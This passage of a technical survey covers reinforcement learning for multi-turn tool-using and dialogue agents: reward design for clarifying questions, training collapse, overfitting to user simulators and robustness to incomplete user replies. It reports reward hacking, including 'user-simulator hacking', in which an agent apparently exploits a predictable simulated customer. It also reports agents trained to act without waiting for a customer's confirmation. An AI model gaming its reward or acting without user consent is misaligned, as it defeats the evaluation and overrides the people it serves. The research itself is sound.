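The agents in those runs got worse but still worked. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which agents stopped working almost entirely. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. The reward was 1 if both the final state and the sequence of calls were right, and 0 otherwise. After training with GRPO alone, the smaller model's average score fell from 3.5% to 0 and the larger one's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

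The cause was that training made some of the special markers a model writes to open a tool call or end its turn far too probable. At first these markers appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences. Later the smaller model wrote little except a marker opening a tool call, immediately followed by the one ending its turn. An all-or-nothing reward cannot correct this precisely, because it gives the same score for a misplaced marker as for a wrong flight number.

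The models still had the underlying skill. On a second benchmark, which prescribes its own format for tool calls, the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%. When Hao and colleagues ran that benchmark in the model's usual format, the collapsed model scored 0% and the untrained model scored 31.6%.

Training the models to imitate correct solutions before reinforcement learning helped the smaller model, but the larger one still ended at 0. Hao and colleagues suspect that its imitation data and its later prompts used different formats. Mixing correct solutions or hints into the reinforcement learning itself hardly helped either model. Alternating imitation with reinforcement learning worked better. After each round of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on correct solutions to the tasks it had failed on every attempt. This raised the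 scores to 20% and 23.25%. Adding written analyses of the mistakes gave 25.75% and 19.5%.

Although alternating training countered the collapse, the smaller model scored only 8.75% in the unfamiliar format after the first kind and 12% after the second, less than half its score before any training. It is unclear how far the collapse extends to larger models or other settings. The penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001, whereas Modecrua and colleagues used between 0.04 and 0.2 for their smaller model. A stronger penalty might have slowed the collapse.

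### Paying a question for its information

An agent's question to a user is useful if the answer brings the agent closer to solving the task. IGPO, a method for search agents described in *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), rewards each turn before the last by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The last turn earns the ordinary outcome reward.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, apply a similar idea to clarifying questions. One of their examples asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks for "more context" only gets the request repeated and then answers wrongly. Their trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019 and answers correctly. To reward the better question, they compare how probable the correct answer $y^*$ is with and without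 the user's reply $u_t$ in the conversation $h_t$:

$$IG_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \text{ without } u_t)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. The question earns 0.3 times that, or 0.42 points, while a fully correct answer earns 1. A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 points for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 points for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly.

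The table shows what each part contributed on 1,952 questions about financial reports. Answer quality is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
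| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model that computes $P_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen during training. When Li and colleagues computed $P_{\text{ref}}$ with the model being trained instead, answer quality dropped to 0.607, lower than with no information reward. They think the reward drifted as the model changed. Each of these results comes from a single training run. A model trained with the full reward also often asks for clarification unnecessarily. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 questions it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

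Kong and colleagues' method, which needs no correct answer, measures how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. It compares the probability of the agent's actual next action with the probability that action would have had if the reply had been "No information found." This signal has the most weight when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, and less as outcomes differ. They report gains of 14% to 16% over methods based on GRPO. They also prove that an agent must gain a minimum amount of information to succeed. For example, it needs at least 1.56 nats to identify one of eight equally likely intentions 90% of the time. But gaining that much does not ensure success, because an irrelevant reply can also change what the agent does.

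In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang and colleagues solve the credit problem more directly, by comparing different questions asked at the same point in a conversation. Before training, they map out possible conversations and count two as being in the same state if they have uncovered the same facts. Each question earns points for the new facts it uncovers, up to a cap, plus the average final reward of the conversations that continue from there. A question that uncovers nothing new earns the average for its current state minus the penalty for a turn.

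With this training, a 27-billion-parameter model asked a question after 91.2% of very vague requests, up from 2%, and after only 5.2% of complete ones. Without the reward for later turns, the final answers covered less of what users wanted, and scores on very vague requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The simulated user always answered relevant questions helpfully, so the gains would probably be smaller with real users.

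### Which methods keep the original objective

The telescoping sum gives a test for each method. An added reward is safe if its total over the whole conversation is a constant that the policy cannot influence.

| Method | What it adds | Original objective |
|---|---|---|
| *Turn-PPO* | A better estimate of each turn's credit | Kept |
| Shaping by Su and colleagues | A difference of potentials | Kept if the final potential is zero |
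| Trimming by Lu and colleagues | Rewards for partial goals | Changed |
| Calibrated rewards by Modecrua and colleagues | Fixed rewards for types of tool call | Replaced |
| Alternating training by Hao and colleagues | Imitation of correct solutions | Reward kept, second objective added |
| IGPO | Change in the probability of the answer | Replaced, though nearly potential-based |
| Information reward by Li and colleagues | Capped information gain and a bonus for when to ask | Replaced |
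| Information reward by Kong and colleagues | Influence of the reply on the next action | Replaced, most strongly when outcomes tie |
| Question rewards by Zhang and colleagues | New facts and expected final reward | Replaced |

IGPO is close to potential-based shaping, with the probability of the correct answer as the potential. Each turn's reward is the increase in that probability. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the two turns receive rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, and their sum depends only on the first and last values. But the final turn doesn't subtract the 0.9, as shaping would require, so the agent keeps a bonus for reaching a promising state even if it then answers wrongly. The potential also shifts during training because it comes from the model being trained.

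Gains and losses cancel less fully in Li and colleagues' reward because it limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2. If one reply lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability by 2 and the next raises it by 2, the agent has learned nothing overall but earns 0.3 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.45 points. A limit of three questions restricts how often this can happen. Kong and colleagues' weighting can favour extra questions on tasks the agent has already mastered, because outcomes also tie when every attempt succeeds, and the update then depends on the information reward alone.

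Zhang and colleagues reward each new fact twice, once directly and once through the quality of the final answer. Removing the direct reward would bring the total closer to the original objective, but in their test this slightly lowered answer coverage, from 0.64 to 0.60, on requests with an unclear purpose. Li and colleagues' full reward also improved answer quality, the original objective. A changed reward can produce a better policy even by the original standard, as with the larger success bonuses that Ultes and colleagues tried.

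## Policies that fit their user simulator

During training, nearly all the conversations that the reward scores are with a user simulator. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) treats this training as a starting point from which the policy can continue learning with real users. How useful that starting point is depends on which of the simulator's patterns the policy learns.

### Three kinds of simulator

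The agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007, follows hand-written rules and became the usual tool for training booking systems. Suppose it draws the goal of finding a cheap Thai restaurant in the centre and getting the phone number. It puts the cuisine, the area, the price, a request for the number and a goodbye on a stack, and takes one or more items off the top each turn. If the system asks about the price, a rule moves the price to the top. If the system finds no match, another rule changes the goal, say from Thai to Chinese. The basic version outputs formal records such as "inform: food = Thai" instead of sentences. The simulator needs no recorded dialogues, but it leaves out any behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for.

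A learned simulator imitates recorded users. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) describes one built from 1,609 conversations between people and a restaurant system. At each turn, its input covers what the system just did, which of the user's requests are still open, which wishes the system has misunderstood, and which slots the user cares about. One recurrent network processes the input from all turns so far, and a second generates the reply by sampling one word at a time, so the same situation can produce different replies. A simulator like this can reproduce wording and habits that its designers didn't think of. But the recordings don't show how users would answer questions the recorded system never asked, so the simulator has to extrapolate.

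A prompted language model can simulate a user from written instructions that give its role and task, as in tau-bench, without rules or a corpus. But developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIMESIS* that this makes them too cooperative and explicit, and too similar to one another, to pass for users. Real users leave preferences unstated, change their requirements and answer questions incompletely, and agents succeed less often with them than with these simulators.

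### How a policy comes to depend on its simulator

Suppose an agenda-based simulator answers the open question "What would you like?" by listing its area, cuisine and price range. A policy that asks this and then books needs two turns, so it earns 18 points under the 20-point reward. Asking for the three slots separately takes four turns and earns 16, so training favours the open question.

Suppose that with a second simulator, 60% of users answer the open question with the cuisine alone. The policy has never been in that situation, so training has not corrected its estimates of what to do there. If it happens to repeat the open question until the 25-turn limit, it scores −25 points with these users and 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × (−25) = −7.8 points on average. Asking the three narrow questions would still have scored 16 points.

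The policy's two-point advantage came from a habit of the first simulator. The policy earns the same point for saving a turn whether it drops a pointless question or relies on an unusually forthcoming user.

A turn penalty also rewards a policy for packing many actions into one turn. A simulator can process any amount of information at once, but a person soon has too much to take in. *ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, therefore tracks the number of actions per turn. It also tracks how often the policy asks, informs or recommends, because an odd distribution can reveal that the policy is exploiting the simulator. The success rate would not show either problem.

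### An agenda against a neural network

Testing policies on a simulator they weren't trained with can expose such habits. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies with an agenda-based simulator and five with their neural one, using the 20-point reward and 4,000 conversations per policy. They then tested every policy on 1,000 conversations with each simulator. The average lengths in the table are calculated from the rewards they report.

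| Trained with | Success with agenda | Success with neural | Turns with agenda | Turns with neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% | 7.6 | 6.9 |

The policies trained with the neural simulator transferred well, but the agenda-trained policies did not. With the neural simulator, the agenda-trained policies needed about seven turns when they succeeded, while their failed conversations averaged nearly the 25-turn limit. They seem to have got stuck, much like the policy that keeps repeating its open question.

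Parsing errors may account for part of the gap. The neural simulator produces sentences, which a rule-based parser has to convert back into formal records. The agenda-based simulator produces those records directly, so policies trained with it may have had little exposure to the parser's mistakes.

The neural-trained policies also did better with people, but by a much smaller margin than with the neural simulator. Kreyssig and colleagues tested two policies from each group, each in 250 conversations. Callers judged 91.8% and 93.4% of conversations with the neural-trained policies successful, compared with 90.0% and 88.5% for the agenda-trained ones. The agenda-trained policy that scored 90.0% with callers had succeeded in only 71.5% of its conversations with the neural simulator.

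### Six simulators and six policies

It is hard to tell from only two simulators why a policy fails to transfer between them. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) describes six, which differ in how they choose what to say and how they word it. Three choose what to say by agenda rules, and three use a network trained on recorded restaurant conversations. For wording, five of the six use handwritten templates (T), sentences retrieved from the recordings (R) or sentences generated by a network (G). The sixth, a learned simulator, uses a single end-to-end network (E) for both steps.

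They trained a policy with each simulator, giving 1 point for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each additional turn, with a limit of ten turns. Each policy then held 200 conversations with every simulator. They also had 100 people try each policy and say whether it had solved their problem. A partial solution counted as half a success. The table gives success rates in percent, with each policy's result on its training simulator in bold.

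| Trained with | Agenda T | Agenda R | Agenda G | Learned T | Learned R | Learned E | Average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda T | **97.5** | 54.0 | 72.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Agenda R | 96.0 | **90.0** | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Agenda G | 79.0 | 78.5 | **95.0** | 98.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned T | 30.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | **99.0** | 97.5 | 84.0 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
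| Learned R | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 96.5 | **93.5** | 70.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Learned E | 20.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | **77.0** | 46.1 | 60.7 |

A policy can fail when only the wording of the user's sentences changes. The first two simulators follow the same agenda rules, yet the success rate of the policy trained on templates dropped from 97.5% to 54.0% when the sentences came from real conversations instead. The policy's state included word counts from the user's latest sentence, so it could learn to react to particular words. The template simulator used 180 different words and the retrieval simulator 383. The policy trained on the retrieval simulator still succeeded 96.0% of the time when tested on templates.

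The policies trained with learned simulators failed for a different reason, succeeding in at most 35.5% of conversations with any agenda-based simulator. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators mostly followed the common paths through the recorded conversations. Unlike the agenda-based simulators, they had no explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, so their policies had little practice with that request. These policies did far better with people, and two of the three solved about 80% of problems. The agenda-based simulators may make the request more often than people do.

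A policy's success with its own simulator poorly predicted its success with people. Excluding the end-to-end policy, which people liked least, the correlation between the two is −0.76 across five policies. When a policy's success is averaged over all six simulators, the correlation with its success with people is +0.80. Five policies are too few to trust either number, but both support Shi and colleagues' advice to test on several simulators when testing with people is too expensive.

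They also asked ten volunteers to read simulated conversations and rate the simulators from 1 to 5. The learned simulator with templates got the highest overall score, 4.74, and its policy solved 78.1% of people's problems. The agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences scored 3.74, but its policy did best with people and satisfied them most. Readers preferred fluent, coherent conversations, but the policy benefited from varied ones, so a simulator that reads like a real user can still be poor for training.

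### Overfitting or a harder user

Success can also drop because the second simulator is harder for every policy. Comparing the policy with one trained on the second simulator helps separate this cause from overfitting to the first. In Kreyssig and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on the agenda-based simulator scored 51 points lower on the neural simulator than policies trained on the neural simulator, so its difficulty does not explain this gap.

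The comparison gives a different result in Lin, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), *GenTUS*. GenTUS is a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on recorded conversations to choose what the user says and word it at the same time. The study compares it with two versions of an agenda-based simulator, one worded by templates and the other by a language model. Each policy trained on 200,000 conversations, with 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. The simulator results are averages over five policies. The last column gives the success rate of one policy per simulator in 300 conversations with people.

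| Trained with | Agenda, templates | Agenda, language model | GenTUS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Agenda, language model | 74% | 57% | 45% | 79% |
| GenTUS | 68% | 43% | 53% | 86% |

Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator with templates fell from 78% to 50% when tested with GenTUS. But policies trained on GenTUS itself reached only 53%, so nearly all of the 28-point drop reflects a harder user.

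Averaging over the three simulators would rank the policies in the opposite order from people, which weakens the case for trusting such averages. Two of the three test simulators here share the same agenda rules, so the average mainly measures how well a policy fits those rules. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had three simulators of each kind. Lin and colleagues also gave people only the policy that had scored best with its own training simulator, so luck may have affected the human results somewhat.

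*ConvLab-3* repeats the exercise with GenTUS, an agenda-based simulator and TUS, a learned simulator that produces formal records without wording:

| Trained with | Agenda | TUS | GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% |
| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% |

Here the policy trained on GenTUS was the best on two of the three simulators and only 4 points behind on the third. It beat the TUS-trained policy on TUS by 7 points, so the TUS-trained policy was not optimal for its own simulator. The GenTUS-trained policy seems to have learned something from a harder user that the other did not learn from TUS. The agenda-trained policy was best only on the agenda simulator, which was the easiest for all three policies.

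### A policy that kept its score

A policy trained with one simulator can still work well with others. *User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Gür, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy for booking cinema tickets, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with an agenda-based simulator. It then tested the policy on 1,000 goals with each of five neural simulators not used in its training. The policy got every detail of the user's goal right in 94.3% to 96.2% of conversations, depending on the simulator. A policy trained only by imitation did so in 75.7% to 91.9%, and its conversations were longer with all five simulators.

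The difference is probably due mainly to the neural simulators' training data. Gür and colleagues trained theirs on conversations between a scripted system and an agenda-based simulator, so they imitated the kind of user the policy had already encountered. Kreyssig and colleagues' simulator was trained on data from people.

The five simulators were also very predictable. Gür and colleagues measured the perplexity of the simulators' responses, which is 1 if a given system turn always gets the same kind of response, and found values between 1.03 and 1.15 in conversations with the reinforcement-learning policy. The policy's early training by imitation may have helped too, by giving it sensible actions for situations its own simulator rarely produced.

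In this experiment, reinforcement learning with a simulator made the policy steadier than imitation alone did, so such training does not always make a policy brittle. The experiment provides much less evidence about transfer to users with different habits.

### When the simulated user is too predictable

With a language model as the user, researchers can change how predictable the user is without changing anything else. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to handle customer-service tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and the reward depended on how closely the database matched a target state. In one run the customer had a temperature of 0.1 and in the other 1.0. The temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next word to

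$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If one word is twice as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable at 0.1. At the lower temperature, the simulated customer therefore gives nearly the same reply whenever the conversation is the same.

The agent trained with the more predictable customer, at 0.1, earned more reward and learned faster. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on tau2-bench as training went on. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the agent trained at 0.1 kept its high score. With GPT-4.1, which it had not trained with, its score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually scored higher than the agent trained at 0.1.

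Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The higher training reward is weak evidence for this, since a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The late decline with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, because the score with DeepSeek didn't fall over the same period. But they show no conversation in which the agent uses such phrasings, so what it learned remains unknown. Checking the database doesn't prevent this problem, because the agent may really have completed the tasks, but in a way that worked only with one simulated customer.

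Kreyssig and colleagues saw a milder version of the same decline. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, the policies they trained with the neural simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0% success when tested with the agenda-based simulator. Success fell in all five runs, while average success with the neural simulator rose from 95.4% to 96.6%. In both experiments, a developer who watched only the training simulator would have kept training, but could have stopped earlier by also testing with an unfamiliar simulator.

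The choice of simulated customer also affects the main result of *LOGIGEN*. Its best model, trained with the more varied customer, scored 79.5% on tau2-bench, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing for that model, while GPT-4.1 played the customer in GPT-5's test.

### What variety repairs

The booking example shows why a more varied user helps. Let $q$ be the share of training users drawn from the second simulator. The policy that asks the open question and gets stuck on partial answers earns $18(1-q) - 7.8q$ on average, and the policy with narrow questions earns 16. The open question is better only if

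$$q < \frac{2}{25.8} \approx 0.078$$

If more than about 8% of the training users come from the second simulator, the habit no longer increases the policy's expected reward. The policy also encounters partial answers in training, so instead of repeating itself, it can learn to ask for the missing slots, which would be better than either original plan.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares a policy that fits its user simulator to a robot that trains in one simulated world and may fail in another. To prevent this, engineers vary properties such as friction during the robot's training. Similarly, an agent that must cooperate with others can train with many different partners. The paper also tests assistants trained on different simulators by having people use them.

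A higher temperature adds only a limited kind of variety. If a model playing a customer refuses to answer a question once in a thousand times, a temperature of 1.0 does not change that rate. Zeng and colleagues propose using several different language models as customers, giving them different personalities and having them interrupt at random, but they have not tested this.

Another way to make the simulated user change is to train the simulator along with the policy. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes a method in which both receive the same reward. The simulator then changes in ways that make success easier, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two may exploit the task together.

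Phan and colleagues instead trained a simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. They trained the nine-billion-parameter model on human conversations and people's reports of what they had been thinking. They also trained it to reproduce 13 behaviours observed in real users, such as gradually raising their demands or not cooperating with a clarifying question. They then used GRPO to train one agent with this simulator and another with a prompted GPT-5.5, and tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered before.

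The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. It led by 4.3 points even when GPT-5.6 played the user, although the other agent had trained with that model's predecessor, GPT-5.5. All nine comparisons involve the same two agents, so one lucky training run could have produced every gain. The purpose-built simulator was both more realistic and more varied than GPT-5.5, so the experiment can't separate the effects of realism and variety.

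## Misheard input, unforthcoming users and new tasks

In their 2017 benchmark on the PyDial toolkit, Casanueva and colleagues kept one agenda-based user simulator and varied how often the system misheard, how much users volunteered and how large the task was. The algorithms they compared predate language-model agents, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the design makes it possible to see which change hurts a learned policy, whereas swapping one simulator for another changes many things at once.

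### The PyDial benchmark

Simulated users search for restaurants in Cambridge, restaurants in San Francisco or laptops, and can constrain three, six or eleven slots respectively. An error model corrupts 0%, 15% or 30% of the user's meanings (the semantic error rate) and passes the policy several guesses with confidence scores. The simulator resamples 26 parameters for each conversation, such as how often the user repeats something. In one of the six test conditions, it samples them so that users are "unfriendly" and volunteer very little information.

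In four of the conditions, the policy also has an action mask, a set of handwritten rules that block senseless moves. For example, if the user hasn't mentioned a cuisine, the mask stops the policy from trying to confirm one.

Each algorithm learned from 4,000 conversations per task and condition, in ten separate runs. Over all 18 combinations of task and condition, a handwritten policy succeeded in 92.1% of conversations. The best learned policies, with 80.7%, came from GP-SARSA, which estimates Q-values with a Gaussian process. The policy-gradient method eNAC, a form of natural actor-critic, reached 77.2%, and DQN 72.9%. On Cambridge restaurants GP-SARSA was only 2.1 points behind the handwritten policy, but on laptops the best learned policies trailed it by almost 20 points. Training on 10,000 conversations raised DQN's success rate to 78.5% but did not change GP-SARSA's.

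The table gives success rates on the laptop task, where the differences are largest.

| Condition | Handwritten | GP-SARSA | DQN | eNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 97.0% | 89.1% | 70.1% | 91.4% |
| 15% errors | 89.6% | 68.3% | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| 30% errors | 76.1% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 64.6% |
| 15% errors, unfriendly users | 85.1% | 39.5% | 45.5% | 75.8% |
| No errors, no masks | 97.0% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 55.1% |

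Every learned policy in this table was trained under the condition in which it was tested, so the drops come from harder learning problems, not unfamiliar conditions. With unfriendly users, GP-SARSA dropped 29 points and eNAC less than one. When there are eleven slots and the user volunteers nothing, the policy has to learn which questions to ask, and Casanueva and colleagues suggest that eNAC learns this faster. On Cambridge restaurants, which has three slots to ask about, no learned policy dropped more than 5 points with unfriendly users.

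Removing the masks, which tell a policy which moves to ignore, cut eNAC's success from 91.4% to 55.1%. Part of its earlier score therefore came from the designer's knowledge. Without masks, policy-gradient methods need more conversations to learn which moves to ignore. But DQN improved slightly without masks on laptops and went from 65.0% to 84.3% on San Francisco restaurants. Casanueva and colleagues describe DQN as highly unstable on the larger tasks and warn that badly designed masks can rule out good moves, either of which could explain the rise.

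### Training on clean input and testing on noise

Casanueva and colleagues also moved finished policies between error rates. The table shows average scores for Cambridge restaurants under the 20-point reward.

| Policy | Error rate in training | Tested at 0% | Tested at 15% | Tested at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 0% | 13.5 | 0.6 | −4.3 |
| GP-SARSA | 30% | 11.9 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| DQN | 0% | 12.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
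| DQN | 30% | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| eNAC | 0% | 12.4 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| eNAC | 30% | 13.2 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

GP-SARSA trained on clean input scored −4.3 at a 30% error rate, which is worse than saying goodbye at the first turn. It lost little when trained on noisy input and tested on clean input. DQN and eNAC did better on clean input after training on noise than after training on clean input, and DQN came within 0.2 points of the handwritten policy.

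The reward probably explains much of this asymmetry. When the system never mishears, confirming a cuisine loses a point and changes nothing, so the best policy never confirms. At a 30% error rate, that policy reaches uncertain belief states that did not occur in training. Training with noise still includes some conversations in which every answer is heard correctly, so it covers clean input too. The confidence scores may also have contributed, since the error model's parameters came from different data at different error rates.

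Training with noise did not always help, however. On the laptop task, eNAC trained on clean input scored 4.1 at a 30% error rate, while eNAC trained at that rate scored 3.6. At a 15% error rate, the clean-trained version scored 7.3, compared with 6.7 for the version trained at 15%. On a task this large, noise may have made learning so much harder that it cancelled the benefit of practising with errors.

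### Replies that arrive incomplete

Language-model agents also face users who leave things out. *Not Every User Says It All*, from October 2026, tested agents on simulated customers whose replies had pieces missing. The researchers removed the pieces after the customer had written each reply, because instructing it to be vaguer might also have changed its goals and behavior.

A program splits each of the simulated customer's replies into sentences and replaces each sentence, with a probability of 20% or 40%, with the marker "inaudible". It leaves the opening message intact. If a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for a refund to the original card, the agent might receive both requests but see "inaudible" in place of the order number. The simulated customer's input contains its own messages in full, so it doesn't show that the order number was lost.

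The researchers trained two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on the retail tasks of tau2-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent. The column headings give the share of sentences masked in testing.

| Training | tau2-bench, 0% | tau2-bench, 20% | tau2-bench, 40% | ToolWOZ, 0% | ToolWOZ, 20% | ToolWOZ, 40% |
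|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

The agent trained on complete replies lost 12.7 points on tau2-bench when 40% of sentences were masked in testing. Agents trained on incomplete replies scored slightly lower than it at that masking rate, and 7 to 12 points lower when 20% or none of the sentences were masked. On ToolWOZ, training with 20% of sentences masked gave a score 2.5 points higher than training on complete replies when 40% were masked in testing, but three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing the masking rates, or raising them gradually during training, also gave no gain larger than this variation.

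### Why more questions changed little

On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask for what it had missed five times as often after a masked turn. But with 40% of sentences masked, success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the trained one, and both changes are within the noise.

To find out why, the researchers copied 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 4.5 of those points, while asking after every gap recovered 1.3 and telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 1.5. A later audit found errors in how 45 of the 150 conversations were selected. In the other 105, restoring the reply raised success by 11.8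 points and asking once recovered 3.0 of them, so even a well-timed question recovers only part of the loss.

The trained agents also seemed unable to tell which booking details they lacked. When the researchers asked them to list these, they named 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those they had already received. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. These figures depend partly on the faulty selection, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that larger agents might make better use of extra questions.

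The researchers estimate that missing identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, account for only about one of the 12.7 points lost on tau2-bench. During training with 40% masking, the agent asked again in 76% of the cases where such a detail had disappeared, and 94% of those gaps were filled.

Training on complete replies also taught the agent to skip confirmation. When the mask hid a customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead without an answer 78% of the time. Tau2-bench's reward in this experiment depends only on the final database, so an agent earns no extra reward by waiting for permission if the customer would have agreed.

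### Comparing turns in the same situation

The researchers first tried rewarding agents for recovering lost information. This bonus provided a signal different from the task reward in only 2% to 7% of groups of attempts, too few to change behaviour. Rewarding agents for keeping an accurate written record of the conversation also failed, because within a group the accuracy of the record was almost unrelated to success.

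Their eventual method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), uses the record to find turns that are worth comparing:

1. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing, and the results of its last three tool calls. The customer doesn't see this.
2. On ToolWOZ, a program reduces the record to a short key: the pending task and action, which slots have a value, and how the last tool call turned out. The values themselves are left out, so attempts with different dates can share a key.
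3. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task.
4. Each turn in the group has the return $G = 0.95^{k}R$, where $R$ is the final reward and $k$ the number of turns remaining. The program subtracts the group's average return and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards over all eight attempts.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Turns outside any group keep the ordinary advantage.

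Suppose four of eight attempts at a restaurant booking succeed, so GRPO gives every turn of a successful attempt +1 and every turn of a failed one −1. Three attempts reach a point where they know the area, cuisine and number of people but not the day. Two of them ask for the day and finish successfully three and five turns later, with returns of 0.86 and 0.77. The third tries to book without a day and eventually fails, with a return of 0. The average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the extra advantages are +0.63, +0.46 and −1.09, which bring the totals to +1.63, +1.46 and −2.09. The premature booking now gets a larger penalty than the turns before it, and the discount gives the quicker success slightly more credit.

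The next table compares success rates with 40% of sentences masked in training and testing. InfoPO, Kong and colleagues' method, rewards the agent for asking questions that change its next action.

| Benchmark and model size | Untrained | GRPO | InfoPO | STAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion | 40.7% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion | 69.0% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| tau2-bench, 2 billion | 30.7% | 24.0% | 30.2% | 40.6% |
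| tau2-bench, 4 billion | 32.0% | 39.2% | 40.7% | 42.7% |

The smaller model's gain of 16.6 points over GRPO on tau2-bench is inflated because GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training. STAGPO also received partial credit there for failed conversations. On ToolWOZ, the model learned to imitate 33 of its own conversations before reinforcement learning with STAGPO. When GRPO training began the same way, the smaller model reached only 62.5%, or 60.1% if it also wrote the records. The imitation and the records therefore don't explain the gain on ToolWOZ by themselves, which leaves the comparison between turns as the remaining explanation.

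Training on incomplete replies may have helped little. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with STAGPO on complete replies succeeded in 80.8% of ToolWOZ conversations with 40% masking, less than a percentage point below the version trained on masked replies. For the smaller model, the difference was 3.9 points. Most results for the larger model come from a single training run, and neither model is large by current standards. The marker also shows the agent exactly where something is missing, but a person who forgets to mention a date gives no such signal.

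### Moving a policy to a new task

A classical policy is also limited because it chooses from a fixed list of actions. In the PyDial benchmark, five actions apply to any task: offering a match, offering an alternative, giving requested details, asking whether the user needs anything else, and saying goodbye. Each slot adds three more, which ask for its value, confirm it, or have the user choose between values. A task with $n$ slots therefore has $5 + 3n$ actions, which gives 14 for Cambridge restaurants, 23 for San Francisco restaurants and 38 for laptops. A network trained on Cambridge restaurants has no output for confirming a laptop's weight, and its input, the belief state, has no place for the weight.

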